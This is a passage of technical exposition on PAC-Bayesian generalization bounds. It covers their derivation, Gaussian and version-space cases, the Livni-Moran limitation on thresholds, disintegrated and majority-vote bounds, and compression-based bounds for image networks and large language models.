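where L̂ and L are now averages over the random message. Leblanc and colleagues keep each entry of μ between −1 and 1, so the message costs at most b/2, while b binary digits would cost 0.69b. With 1,000 examples, c = 3, b = 8 and no errors, the limit is 3.0%. It applies to the average over messages and not to any single network.

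The reconstruction function can be trained on other tasks instead of designed by hand. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, reads a new sample, selects a few examples, writes a message and produces a classifier. The bound is valid because the hypernetwork was trained without any examples from the new task.

In a test with two interleaved half-circles of points, Leblanc and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 300 tasks that differed in position, rotation and size. On new tasks it picked three widely spaced points, which were enough to classify the data almost perfectly without any message.

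Two experiments with digits show when the approach is useful. In the first, the tasks differed only in which pixels were swapped. The hypernetworks had lower bounds than existing PAC-Bayesian methods, but they did about as well as a network that ignored the sample and always returned the same classifier. In the second, each task was to separate a different pair of digits, so no single classifier could work for all of them. The existing methods had to move far from their priors, and their bounds became uninformative even though their errors on fresh data were competitive. Most of the hypernetworks still had informative bounds, because a few examples and a short message could specify a very different classifier.

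## The PAC-Bayesian bound and the price of moving from prior to posterior

The KL divergence in the bound for random messages comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which applies the same idea to the hypotheses themselves. The Occam bound cannot cover models with real-valued parameters, because any single setting has probability zero. A region of settings can have positive probability, so if many neighbouring settings fit the data about equally well, the learner can return the whole region instead of a single setting.

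Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, reached this idea through luckiness. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, the complexity term in the 1997 paper depended on the volume of a ball that fits inside the set of parameters with no training errors. A large ball means a lucky sample, since a large region of parameter space then fits the data.

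This work inspired McAllester's theorems of 1998, which use neither a luckiness function nor ω-smallness. In the journal version, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester wanted researchers to be able to express their expectations in a prior and still have a guarantee for every distribution of the data. The early theorems covered a learner that draws its hypothesis from the prior restricted to some set. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a bound that covers every posterior.

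### Prior, posterior and Gibbs predictor

We fix the prior P before seeing the examples and choose the posterior Q afterwards. Both are now distributions over single hypotheses. The Gibbs predictor draws a new hypothesis from Q for every input and uses it to predict the label. Its true error R(Q) is the average of R(h) over Q, and its empirical error R̂(Q) is the average of R̂(h) over Q.

The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution has to describe anyone's beliefs. Like the shares in the Occam bound, the prior can be anything fixed in advance, such as a bell curve centred at zero and chosen for convenience. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. A researcher can train a network by any method and let Q be the distribution produced by adding random noise to the final parameters.

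The complexity term contains the KL divergence

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

where Q(h) and P(h) are densities if the parameters are continuous. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound, and under a continuous prior it is infinite.

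The bound below limits only the average error R(Q). Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, distinguishes this average from the error of a single hypothesis drawn from Q and from the error of a weighted vote, both of which need separate results.

### Deriving the bound

The proof begins with one hypothesis h that does not depend on the sample. For any λ > 0, Hoeffding's inequality limits the exponential moment of the gap between its two errors:

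average over samples of e^(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

Next, we average both sides over hypotheses h drawn from the prior. The right side does not depend on h, so it stays the same. We can take the two averages on the left, over samples and over hypotheses, in either order because the quantity being averaged is non-negative. For each sample S, let M(S) be the average of e^(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) over the prior. Then the average of M(S) over samples is at most e^(λ²/(8n)).

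By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

M(S) ≤ e^(λ²/(8n))/δ.

This is the only step in which the bound can fail, and it does not mention Q.

The last step moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function f of the hypothesis and any distribution Q,

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f over P).

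Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved a general form of this change-of-measure inequality in the 1970s. We can rewrite the average over P as an average over Q by weighting each hypothesis by P(h)/Q(h). The average of e^f over P is then at least the average of e^(f − ln(Q/P)) over Q. Because the exponential function is convex, this second average is at least e raised to the average of f − ln(Q/P) over Q. That exponent equals the average of f over Q minus the divergence, so taking logarithms gives the inequality.

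With f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)), the two results combine into the linear form of the PAC-Bayesian bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

The change-of-measure inequality is a fact about distributions and involves no probability over samples, so once M(S) is small, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including one the learner chose by studying the sample. Alquier describes PAC-Bayesian bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to infinite sets, but reports that Olivier Catoni considers them more than that.

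### Where the prior has to be independent of the sample

The proof uses the prior's independence from the sample only when it exchanges the average over hypotheses with the average over samples. Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, justifies this exchange with Fubini's theorem. With a fixed prior, we can pick a hypothesis first, then average over samples and apply Hoeffding's inequality to that hypothesis. If the prior changes with the sample, we cannot hold a hypothesis fixed while the sample varies.

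Suppose a researcher runs the learner that memorises its training labels on 1,000 examples, then puts the whole prior on the hypothesis it returns. That hypothesis has an empirical error of 0 and a true error of 1/2. Since posterior and prior are equal, the divergence is zero, and with the best λ the formula would give an error limit of 3.9%. The proof does not apply here because, for λ = 100, it requires M(S) to average at most e^1.25, and M(S) is e⁵⁰ on every sample.

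The prior may depend on the unknown distribution D, because D is the same for every sample. Catoni shows that the prior with the smallest expected divergence is the average of the learner's posteriors over all samples. With this prior, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the hypothesis drawn, which measures how much the hypothesis reveals about the sample. Calculating this prior requires knowing D, so in practice researchers have to use a less concentrated one.

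### The relative-entropy form

In the linear form, the researcher must choose λ before seeing the data, although the best λ depends on the divergence. McAllester's 2003 theorem has no λ:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1)).

As with the holdout bound, the binary relative entropy kl gives a tighter result when errors are rare. The proof is the same except that n·kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) replaces λ(R(h) − R̂(h)), which requires a new limit on the exponential moment. If h has true error p, the probability of k errors contains the factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The exponential of n·kl(k/n ‖ p) has the same factor in its denominator, so p cancels and the moment is

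Σ C(n, k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to n.

Each term is the probability of getting exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k/n. The sum is at most 2√n. For n = 10,000, the sum is about 126 and the upper bound is 200.

Markov's inequality and the change of measure then bound the average of kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) over Q. Since kl is convex, the relative entropy between the two average errors is no larger. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

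kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 examples, its Gibbs predictor has an empirical error of 2%, the divergence is 500 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm is 8.3, so the right side is 508.3/10,000, or 0.0508. The largest true error compatible with this bound is about 10%. The divergence accounts for nearly all of the complexity term, so lowering δ to one in a million would raise the limit by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

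For the same case, McAllester's square-root form gives 18.0%. The linear form gives 17.9% with the best λ (about 6,300) and 21.8% if the researcher guesses a value twice as large. The table compares the relative-entropy form with its cruder square-root version for other divergences.

| KL divergence | Relative entropy | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 17.9% |
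| 2,000 | 24.1% | 33.7% |

### The price of a set of hypotheses

Let A be a set of hypotheses and let Q be the prior restricted to A. Every hypothesis in A then has a posterior density 1/P(A) times its prior density, so

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(A)).

A divergence of 500 corresponds to a set with about 10⁻²¹⁷ of the prior probability, so a set can be extremely small and still give a useful bound.

The PAC-Bayesian bound can be tighter than the union bound when many candidates fit the data about equally well. Suppose a learner has a million candidates with equal prior probability, and 10,000 of them fit about equally well. The bound's complexity term is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, if the learner selects one of them, but only ln(100), or 4.6, if it draws at random from all 10,000. McAllester notes that the gain can be large for mixtures of decision trees, where exponentially many trees may have similar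 error rates.

The set of hypotheses that make no training errors is called the version space, V. Herbrich, Graepel and Williamson (2004), in *The Structure of Version Space*, use an early PAC-Bayesian theorem to bound the error of a Gibbs predictor that draws from it:

R(Q) ≤ (ln(1/P(V)) + ln(en²/δ))/n.

If the version space V has prior probability P(V) = 10⁻⁶, the error bound for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 is 3.2%, and the relative-entropy form lowers it to 2.1%. The number of features or parameters affects the bound only through P(V).

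By Markov's inequality, at most half of the version space can have an error of twice the average or more. So at least half of these hypotheses have an error below 6.3%, and at least 90% have one below 32%. Herbrich and colleagues call this an egalitarian bound because it applies to most of the version space regardless of the individual hypotheses' properties, but it does not identify which hypotheses are good.

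For linear classifiers, each weight vector of length 1 is a point on a sphere. Each training example rules out the half of the sphere whose classifiers would misclassify it, and the region that remains is the version space. A classifier with a wide margin lies far from every boundary of this region, so a wide margin guarantees a large version space. Herbrich and colleagues conclude that whenever a support vector machine has a small error bound of this type, at least half of the classifiers in the version space have a bound just as small. The advantage of the maximum-margin classifier is that its margin is easy to measure. Their experiments with handwritten digits also showed that classifiers with a small margin can predict very well.

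Valle-Pérez and Louis applied a related bound to neural networks, using the prior probability of the function the network computes on the training set. They tested 19 architectures on five image data sets. The bounds were non-vacuous and followed changes in error across data sets, sample sizes and architectures, but could not capture differences between training algorithms. They regard the evidence for the method's rigour and computational efficiency as promising but not conclusive.

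### The price of moving a Gaussian

For models with real-valued parameters, a common choice is a normal distribution with the same width σ in every direction. Let the prior have its centre at w₀ and the posterior at w. A draw from the posterior is v = w + σz, where z is standard normal noise. The log ratio of the two densities at v is

(|v − w₀|² − |v − w|²)/(2σ²) = (|w − w₀|² + 2σ z·(w − w₀))/(2σ²).

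The average of z is zero, so the term containing it disappears and

KL(Q‖P) = |w − w₀|²/(2σ²).

The divergence is therefore half the squared distance that training moved the centre, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation σ. In the example with a limit of 10%, a divergence of 500 corresponds to a distance of 31.6σ. In a network with a million parameters, that is a root-mean-square movement of about 0.03σ per parameter. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but moving more of them usually increases the distance.

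Doubling σ in both distributions reduces the divergence from 500 to 125, but the extra noise makes the Gibbs predictor err more often. The bound improves only if the empirical error stays below about 5.4%. A Gaussian posterior therefore gives a good bound when large perturbations of the parameters raise the empirical error only slightly. In Alquier's words, "flatter minima" lead to tighter bounds.

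Gaussian distributions also give a margin bound that does not depend on the number of features, as *PAC-Bayes & Margins* shows. Suppose all inputs have length 1, a linear classifier w of length 1 has a margin of 0.2 on 1,000 examples, and the prior is a standard normal distribution centred at zero. If the learner centres the posterior at 12w, its relative entropy to the prior is 12²/2 = 72. The noise causes an error on a training example only if it exceeds 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 standard deviations, which has probability at most 0.8%. The relative-entropy form then gives an error bound of 10.3%, compared with 12.7% from the general compression bound for the perceptron at the same margin. The learner can choose the factor 12 after seeing the data without an additional penalty, because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once.

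### The posterior with the lowest bound

In the linear form, the learner's choice of Q affects only R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The change-of-measure inequality shows that the lowest value comes from the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to

P(h) e^(−λR̂(h)).

This posterior stays close to the prior when λ is small and concentrates on the hypotheses with the fewest errors as λ grows. McAllester proved that for a finite class, the posterior that minimises the square-root bound also has this form, although the bound can have several local minima. A simpler posterior is nearly as good under mild conditions that include a continuous loss. The learner picks a level of empirical error and restricts the prior to hypotheses whose empirical error lies between that level and 1/n above it. The KL divergence term in the bound then depends on the total prior probability of those hypotheses.

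The Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior when λ = n and the loss is the negative log of the probability that a model assigned to the observed label, because e^(−λR̂(h)) is then the likelihood of the data. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) uses this to prove that minimising the bound maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the data under the prior. The negative log loss has no upper limit, so the proof above does not cover it, and the paper extends the theorems to include it.

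### How far the resemblance to luckiness goes

In both frameworks the researcher fixes a rule in advance, and a favourable sample then gives a lower bound. The volume of the version space works much like a luckiness value, since a sample that leaves a larger volume costs less. The two kinds of theorem nevertheless differ in what they require and guarantee:

- A luckiness function needs a matching ω and a proof of smallness for every distribution. Any prior is valid without further proof.
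- A luckiness bound applies to each hypothesis that meets its conditions. The PAC-Bayesian bound applies to an average over the posterior.
- Luckiness can depend directly on the sample, for instance on the VC dimension of the observed inputs. In the PAC-Bayesian bound, the sample matters only through the posterior and its empirical error.

Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that the 1997 paper was closer to luckiness in that it bounded the error of a definite hypothesis. As far as they knew, nobody had shown that its bounds were generally stronger or weaker than the PAC-Bayesian ones.

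von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw the line elsewhere. They write that PAC-Bayesian theory deals with knowledge from before the data and luckiness with knowledge from the sample itself, and that in the PAC-Bayesian approach everything in the complexity term has to be evaluated before seeing the data. This is true of the prior, but the divergence also depends on the posterior and so cannot be calculated until the learner has seen the data.

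In 2020 Valle-Pérez and Louis compared the PAC-Bayesian bound with structural risk minimisation over data-dependent hierarchies. They liken the divergence to ln(1/pᵢ), the penalty for selecting class i. They liken the average empirical error to the penalty for a rich class, because hypotheses that make few errors on the same sample must mostly agree on it. They call these analogies "only intuitive" and conjecture that a more formal connection might be possible.

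Other work has made partial connections. Foster and colleagues derive PAC-Bayesian bounds with data-dependent priors from their results on data-dependent sets of hypotheses. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* gives a one-to-one correspondence between luckiness functions and measures of complexity, but these functions don't define lucky sets, so the correspondence doesn't settle the conjecture.

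### A simple problem on which the bound fails

The penalty for a region depends on how well the prior matches the scale of the problem. In the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), Catoni computes PAC-Bayesian bounds for threshold rules with inputs between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior on the thresholds. In the simplest case, a rule predicts −1 up to some point and +1 beyond it. The version space is the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If the gap is 0.001 wide and there are 1,000 examples, the penalty is ln(1,000), or 6.9, and the bound on the true error is 1.4% for δ = 0.05.

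Now suppose that all the inputs lie 10¹⁰⁰ times closer together around the threshold. The problem is just as easy, since only the order of the inputs matters, but the gap is smaller by the same factor, so the limit rises to 22%. Squeezing the inputs further can make the limit arbitrarily loose.

A better prior would solve this particular problem. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that for thresholds in general no prior is good enough, even one designed with full knowledge of D. Fix a sample size and any algorithm that turns samples into posteriors. Then for every number B, however large, there is a distribution that some threshold labels perfectly and for which, whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16

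KL(Q‖P) > B or R(Q) > 1/4.

So either the bound is useless or the predictor is poor. Yet thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn. Any learner that makes no training errors needs fewer than 50 examples to get an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence. The compression bound also works well for thresholds, because one example is enough to rebuild one. With 1,000 examples, it gives an error bound of 1.0%.

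The proof uses thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to N. Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, to show that on some large subset of these numbers the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the inputs' order and labels. They draw inputs uniformly from that subset and place the true threshold in the middle.

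A good predictor must rarely predict +1 on the left and usually predict it on the right, so the probability of predicting +1 has to jump at one of the training inputs. If that input moves within the gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. Binary search can locate the jump using a few draws from the posterior, so each position of the input produces a recognisably different posterior. A single prior cannot give high probability to all of them. Therefore, for at least a quarter of the positions, the divergence of the posterior from the prior grows almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions.

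The prior may depend on D, but the algorithm may not, because in the proof D is chosen after the algorithm is fixed. A researcher who knew the input distribution could restrict the learner to 100 thresholds at equally spaced percentiles. With a uniform prior on those thresholds, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior would be at most ln(100), about 4.6, whatever the size of N.

### Replies to the limitation result

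One concern in the meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, was that the theorem used the square-root bound, which is far from the tightest. Livni and Moran answered that the relative-entropy bound can fail too. They are right, because an unbounded divergence makes any bound that grows with it vacuous. Reviewers also complained that thresholds on a line are of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result extends to any class that contains thresholds, such as linear classifiers with many features.

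One NeurIPS reviewer argued in a published review that the failure is not surprising at first glance. PAC-Bayesian bounds favour some hypotheses over others, so the number of examples they require depends on which hypothesis is correct. Learning theorists call this non-uniform learning, whereas the result on thresholds requires one sample size that works for every target. The same reviewer was surprised, however, that the hard distribution does not depend on the prior. Another reviewer asked whether the averaging in the Gibbs predictor caused the failure, and complained that the authors had not answered.

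A third reviewer made the strong practical reply that practitioners often round the parameters to a finite grid. If thresholds are stored as 64-bit numbers and the prior is uniform over them, a posterior on a single threshold has a KL divergence from the prior of at most 64 ln 2, or 44.4. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on the error is 5.0%, which is five times the compression bound but far from vacuous.

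Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat. Their theorem requires the sample size to grow only with log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1. With base 2, this is 5 for N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. For a sample of 1,000, the theorem applies only when N exceeds a tower of about a thousand exponentials. The theorem rules out a PAC-Bayesian proof that thresholds are learnable on an infinite domain, but it does not show that the bound fails on data that a computer could store.

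Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, change the theorem instead. They use the pairs of training and ghost examples from the double-sample argument, and let the prior depend on all the pairs but not on which member of each pair is the training example. The prior is then independent of the coin tosses that choose the training examples, so the averages can again be exchanged.

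For thresholds, the prior now has to cover only the different ways of labelling 2n known points. Grünwald and colleagues show that the divergence is at most ln(2n) for a suitable learner that makes no training errors. This is 7.6 for 1,000 examples and does not depend on N. The divergence is at most d ln(2n) for a class of VC dimension d and k ln(2n) for a compression scheme of size k. The prior must ignore the order within each pair, much as a luckiness function must ignore the order of the double sample.

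This restores the rate at which the bound shrinks, but the bound is still too loose to be useful for small samples. In their main theorem, the term for the confidence parameter is about 24 ln(1/δ)/(0.14√n) when some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. At δ = 0.05, this term alone exceeds 1 until the sample has about 270,000 examples. The version that bounds only the average gap over samples lacks this term, but its complexity term is still about 55 percentage points for thresholds with 1,000 examples.

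## Bounds for the single hypothesis that is used

The PAC-Bayesian bound limits the average error of a predictor that draws a new hypothesis for every input. Most people train one hypothesis and use it throughout, and a low average does not guarantee that that hypothesis has a low error. If the average error is 5%, the posterior could give 5% of its weight to hypotheses that are always wrong. A bound on the average can be turned into a bound for a single hypothesis in several ways, and the chosen hypothesis enters the complexity term differently in each.

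### A posterior on one hypothesis

The simplest way is to put the whole posterior on the hypothesis h in use. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), and the bound becomes

kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

This is the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator, which adds about 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 examples and no errors. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derive a bound without the extra term, but it has the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis in place of P(h), so it matches the Occam bound only if the prior is uniform. A researcher with a single hypothesis can use the Occam bound.

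Neither bound works with a continuous prior, so a researcher whose model has real-valued parameters must either keep some randomness in the posterior or restrict the prior to a countable list of hypotheses.

### Drawing one hypothesis and keeping it

A disintegrated bound applies to a hypothesis that the learner draws once from the posterior and then keeps. Catoni proved such bounds in 2007, as did Blanchard and Fleuret in *Occam's Hammer*. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues give a general version with a short proof in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020).

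Fix an algorithm that turns each sample into a posterior Q. Draw a sample, then draw h from Q, and consider the quantity

e^(n·kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h))) · P(h)/Q(h).

When we average over h drawn from Q, the factor P(h)/Q(h) turns the result into an average over the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so we can average over samples first, and the exponential moment is then at most 2√n, as in the ordinary PAC-Bayesian proof. By Markov's inequality, the quantity exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

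kl(R̂(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

For a single hypothesis h drawn from the posterior Q, the complexity term contains ln(Q(h)/P(h)), where P is the prior, instead of the KL divergence, which is the average of this quantity over Q. The value is negative if h is more likely under the prior than under the posterior.

The probability is now over both the sample and the draw, and failures may be more frequent for some samples than for others. With δ = 0.05, the bound could fail for half or more of the possible draws on up to 10% of samples.

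The guarantee also covers only one draw. A researcher who draws 100 hypotheses and keeps the one with the lowest limit has to divide δ by 100, which adds 4.6 to the numerator. Unlike the averaged bound, which holds for all posteriors at once, the disintegrated bound holds for a single algorithm, so any tuning has to be part of that algorithm.

The error limit for a single draw is often only slightly higher than the limit for the average. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, an average empirical error of 2% and a divergence of 500, the limit on the average error was 10.0%. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of equal width, the log ratio at a random draw is normally distributed, with mean 500 and standard deviation 31.6. About 98% of draws are less than two standard deviations above the mean. If such a draw also has an empirical error of 2%, the limit on its error is at most 10.7%.

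In 2024 Paul Viallard and colleagues published a version whose complexity term does not vary with the draw. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) restates it. This version replaces the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but has an adjustable order λ > 1, and its term for δ is larger. For two Gaussians of equal width, the Rényi divergence is λ times the KL divergence. In the same example, the limit is 12.8% for λ = 1.5 and 11.0% for the best λ, but the researcher has to choose λ in advance.

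Disintegrated bounds still need noise. As the posterior becomes narrower, its density at the drawn hypothesis grows without limit, and so does the log ratio. For a network with a million parameters, halving the width of a Gaussian posterior that was as wide as the prior adds about 318,000 to the average log ratio. The bound therefore covers a network whose parameters have had random noise added once and then kept fixed, not the network that training produced.

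### Margins and majority votes

Another approach is to predict by a majority vote of the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, which involves no randomness. If there are two possible labels and the vote is wrong on an example, hypotheses with at least half of the posterior weight are wrong on it too, so the error of the vote is at most twice the average error R(Q).

*PAC-Bayes & Margins* applies this to linear classifiers. If the posterior adds symmetric noise to a multiple of the weight vector w, the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the output at any input, so more than half of the drawn classifiers agree with w. Their majority vote is therefore the original classifier. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.2, the average error was at most 10.3%, so the original classifier's error is at most twice that, or 20.6%.

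The factor of two is a serious drawback when the classifier makes many errors. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* therefore gives a second bound, which limits how often the noise changes an output by more than half the margin. Apart from these rare cases, if w errs on an example, the noisy classifier gives that example less than half the original margin. This avoids doubling the error but requires relatively less noise, which makes the divergence about four times as large. In the example with no training errors, the second bound is about 29%, worse than the 20.6% from doubling. But if 30% of the training examples fall short of the margin, doubling gives a bound of about 60% even for an enormous sample, whereas the second bound approaches 30%.

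Doubling the average error also takes no account of voters making different mistakes, which is the reason for combining different classifiers. Suppose three voters with equal weights each err on 20% of inputs, and no two err on the same input. Their majority vote is always right, but doubling the average error gives a bound of 40%. Other bounds use the probability that two randomly drawn voters both err, or that they disagree. In this example, four times the probability of a joint error gives 27%, and the "C-bound", which also uses disagreement, gives 23%. These figures assume that the true rates are known, and estimating them from a sample makes the bounds looser.

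In 2021 Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues put the prior and posterior on the voting weights instead of on the voters. Each set of weights defines a complete vote, so the PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds the average error of these votes directly, without a factor of two. The predictor is still random, because it draws new weights for each input.

Bastian and colleagues combine this idea with disintegration. Their algorithm chooses a posterior over weights by minimising the bound, then draws one set of weights and keeps it. The complexity term contains either the log density ratio at those weights or the Rényi divergence. They tested both versions with δ = 0.05. For two-class tasks, they used decision stumps as voters, with ten thresholds per feature fixed in advance.

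All the methods had similar errors on fresh data. The two disintegrated bounds were tighter on every data set than the bounds based on doubling or joint errors, which were vacuous on a protein data set. The bounds for randomly drawn votes were usually slightly tighter still. The log-ratio disintegrated bound was consistently tighter than the Rényi one, but the Rényi one was easier to optimise and faster to train.

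For tasks with more than two classes, the guarantee is weaker than the phrase "a single deterministic majority vote" suggests. The algorithm splits the sample in two, trains a random forest on each half, and uses the other half to set that forest's voting weights and calculate its bound. The theorem limits the average error of the two resulting votes, so one of them could have an error up to twice the limit.

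### A prior based on code length

The remaining option is to restrict the prior to a countable list of hypotheses. Rounding the parameters of a network to a few values makes the list finite, but a uniform prior over all such networks is useless if there are millions of parameters. The code-length prior from the Occam bound does better because it favours networks with short descriptions. A code of ℓ bits adds ℓ ln 2 to the numerator, plus about 2 ln ℓ if the code does not mark its own end.

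*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) applies this bound to a learner that returns the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data. If a rule with a 1,000-bit description determines the labels, the learner's hypothesis is at most 1,000 bits long, because the rule itself is consistent with the data. With 10,000 examples, the hypothesis's true error is at most 7.0%. Nobody can search all networks for the shortest consistent one, so researchers train networks in ways that keep their descriptions short.

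A short code is evidence of generalisation because networks with short codes can fit only a small fraction of the possible labellings. If the labels of 1,000 examples are coin flips, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely labellings but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ codes of at most 900 bits, so the chance that at least one network with such a code fits all the labels is below 2⁻⁹⁹.

### Image classifiers

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) start from random parameters and train them only within a random subspace of a few thousand dimensions. They round the coordinates in that subspace to a few learned levels and encode them so that common levels take fewer bits. A fixed seed generates the starting point and subspace, so the code only has to contain the coordinates, the levels and the settings the researcher chose. The table shows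 their bounds for δ = 0.05.

| Images | Network | Code length | Error bound | Bound after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet20 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small convolutional network | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | MobileViT | 46.3 KB | about 94% | – |

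All of these bounds beat random guessing, though only slightly for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The previous best compression bound for MNIST was 46%, with a code of about 6 KB. For the last column, training began from a network trained on a different set of images, and the code described only the change. Both CIFAR bounds in that column are for a larger network, EfficientNet-B0, but the code for the change was shorter than the code for the small network trained from scratch.

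When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension. Convolutional networks fit ordinary images with shorter codes than fully connected networks did, but they needed longer codes and had worse bounds on images with shuffled pixels.

These bounds apply to the compressed networks, not to the same architectures trained in the ordinary way. For MNIST, a code of 0.38 KB and 60,000 training images would give a limit of about 3.6% if the network made no training errors. Most of the 11.6% therefore comes from the compressed network's errors on the training images. *Position* (2025) objects that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme, since ordinary networks often have almost no training error. *Position* also found that the divergence hardly changed as the training set grew, which suggests that the code length reflects the chosen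 subspace more than the amount the network learned from the data. The bound remains valid and still falls as n grows, because the divergence is divided by n.

### Language models

Language models present two further difficulties. The tokens they learn to predict, which are words or parts of words, are not independent within a document. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, has no upper limit.

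Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat each document as one example and use its average loss per token. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which gets weight α. The loss then lies in an interval of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 0.1, Δ is about 19 bits. For m documents, the bound is

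R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

A larger α narrows the interval but makes the predictions worse, so the researchers choose the best value after training and include it in the code. They can also estimate the empirical loss from a random sample of 10,000 training documents, which adds a second square-root term to the bound.

SubLoRA, the method used to compress the models, starts from random parameters. It writes the change to each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and restricts the entries of those matrices to a random subspace. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model trained on the OpenWebText collection of web pages. Random guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

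| Model | Bound, bits per token | Loss on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Subspace only | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 4.4 |

The model from ordinary training predicts by far the best, but its bound is vacuous because its code is too long. The SubLoRA model has a useful bound but often produces ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues call their results a mathematical proof that large language models can generalise beyond their training data. Their proof applies to heavily compressed models with the same architecture and does not carry over to the models people use.

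They also report that larger models have better bounds. Across five sizes from 124 to 849 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 11.95 to 12.12 bits. The smallest model had the worst bound, but the other models' bounds did not improve steadily with size, and the bounds on how often the model's first choice is wrong showed no clear trend. The researchers tried fewer settings for the larger models, which may have made their bounds worse.

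### Counting tokens instead of documents

A collection of text contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that uses the number of tokens as its sample size can stay informative when the model's code is much longer. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound from Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each term to depend on earlier ones.

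They applied it to LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and to the Amber data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. They compressed the trained models only by rounding each parameter to 2, 3 or 4 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the code for the 70-billion-parameter model is 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits long. If Δ is 18 bits, the complexity term is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a total loss of 15 bits per token for random guessing. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for deployed models that write good text, although each bound applies to the rounded version of the model with smoothed predictions.

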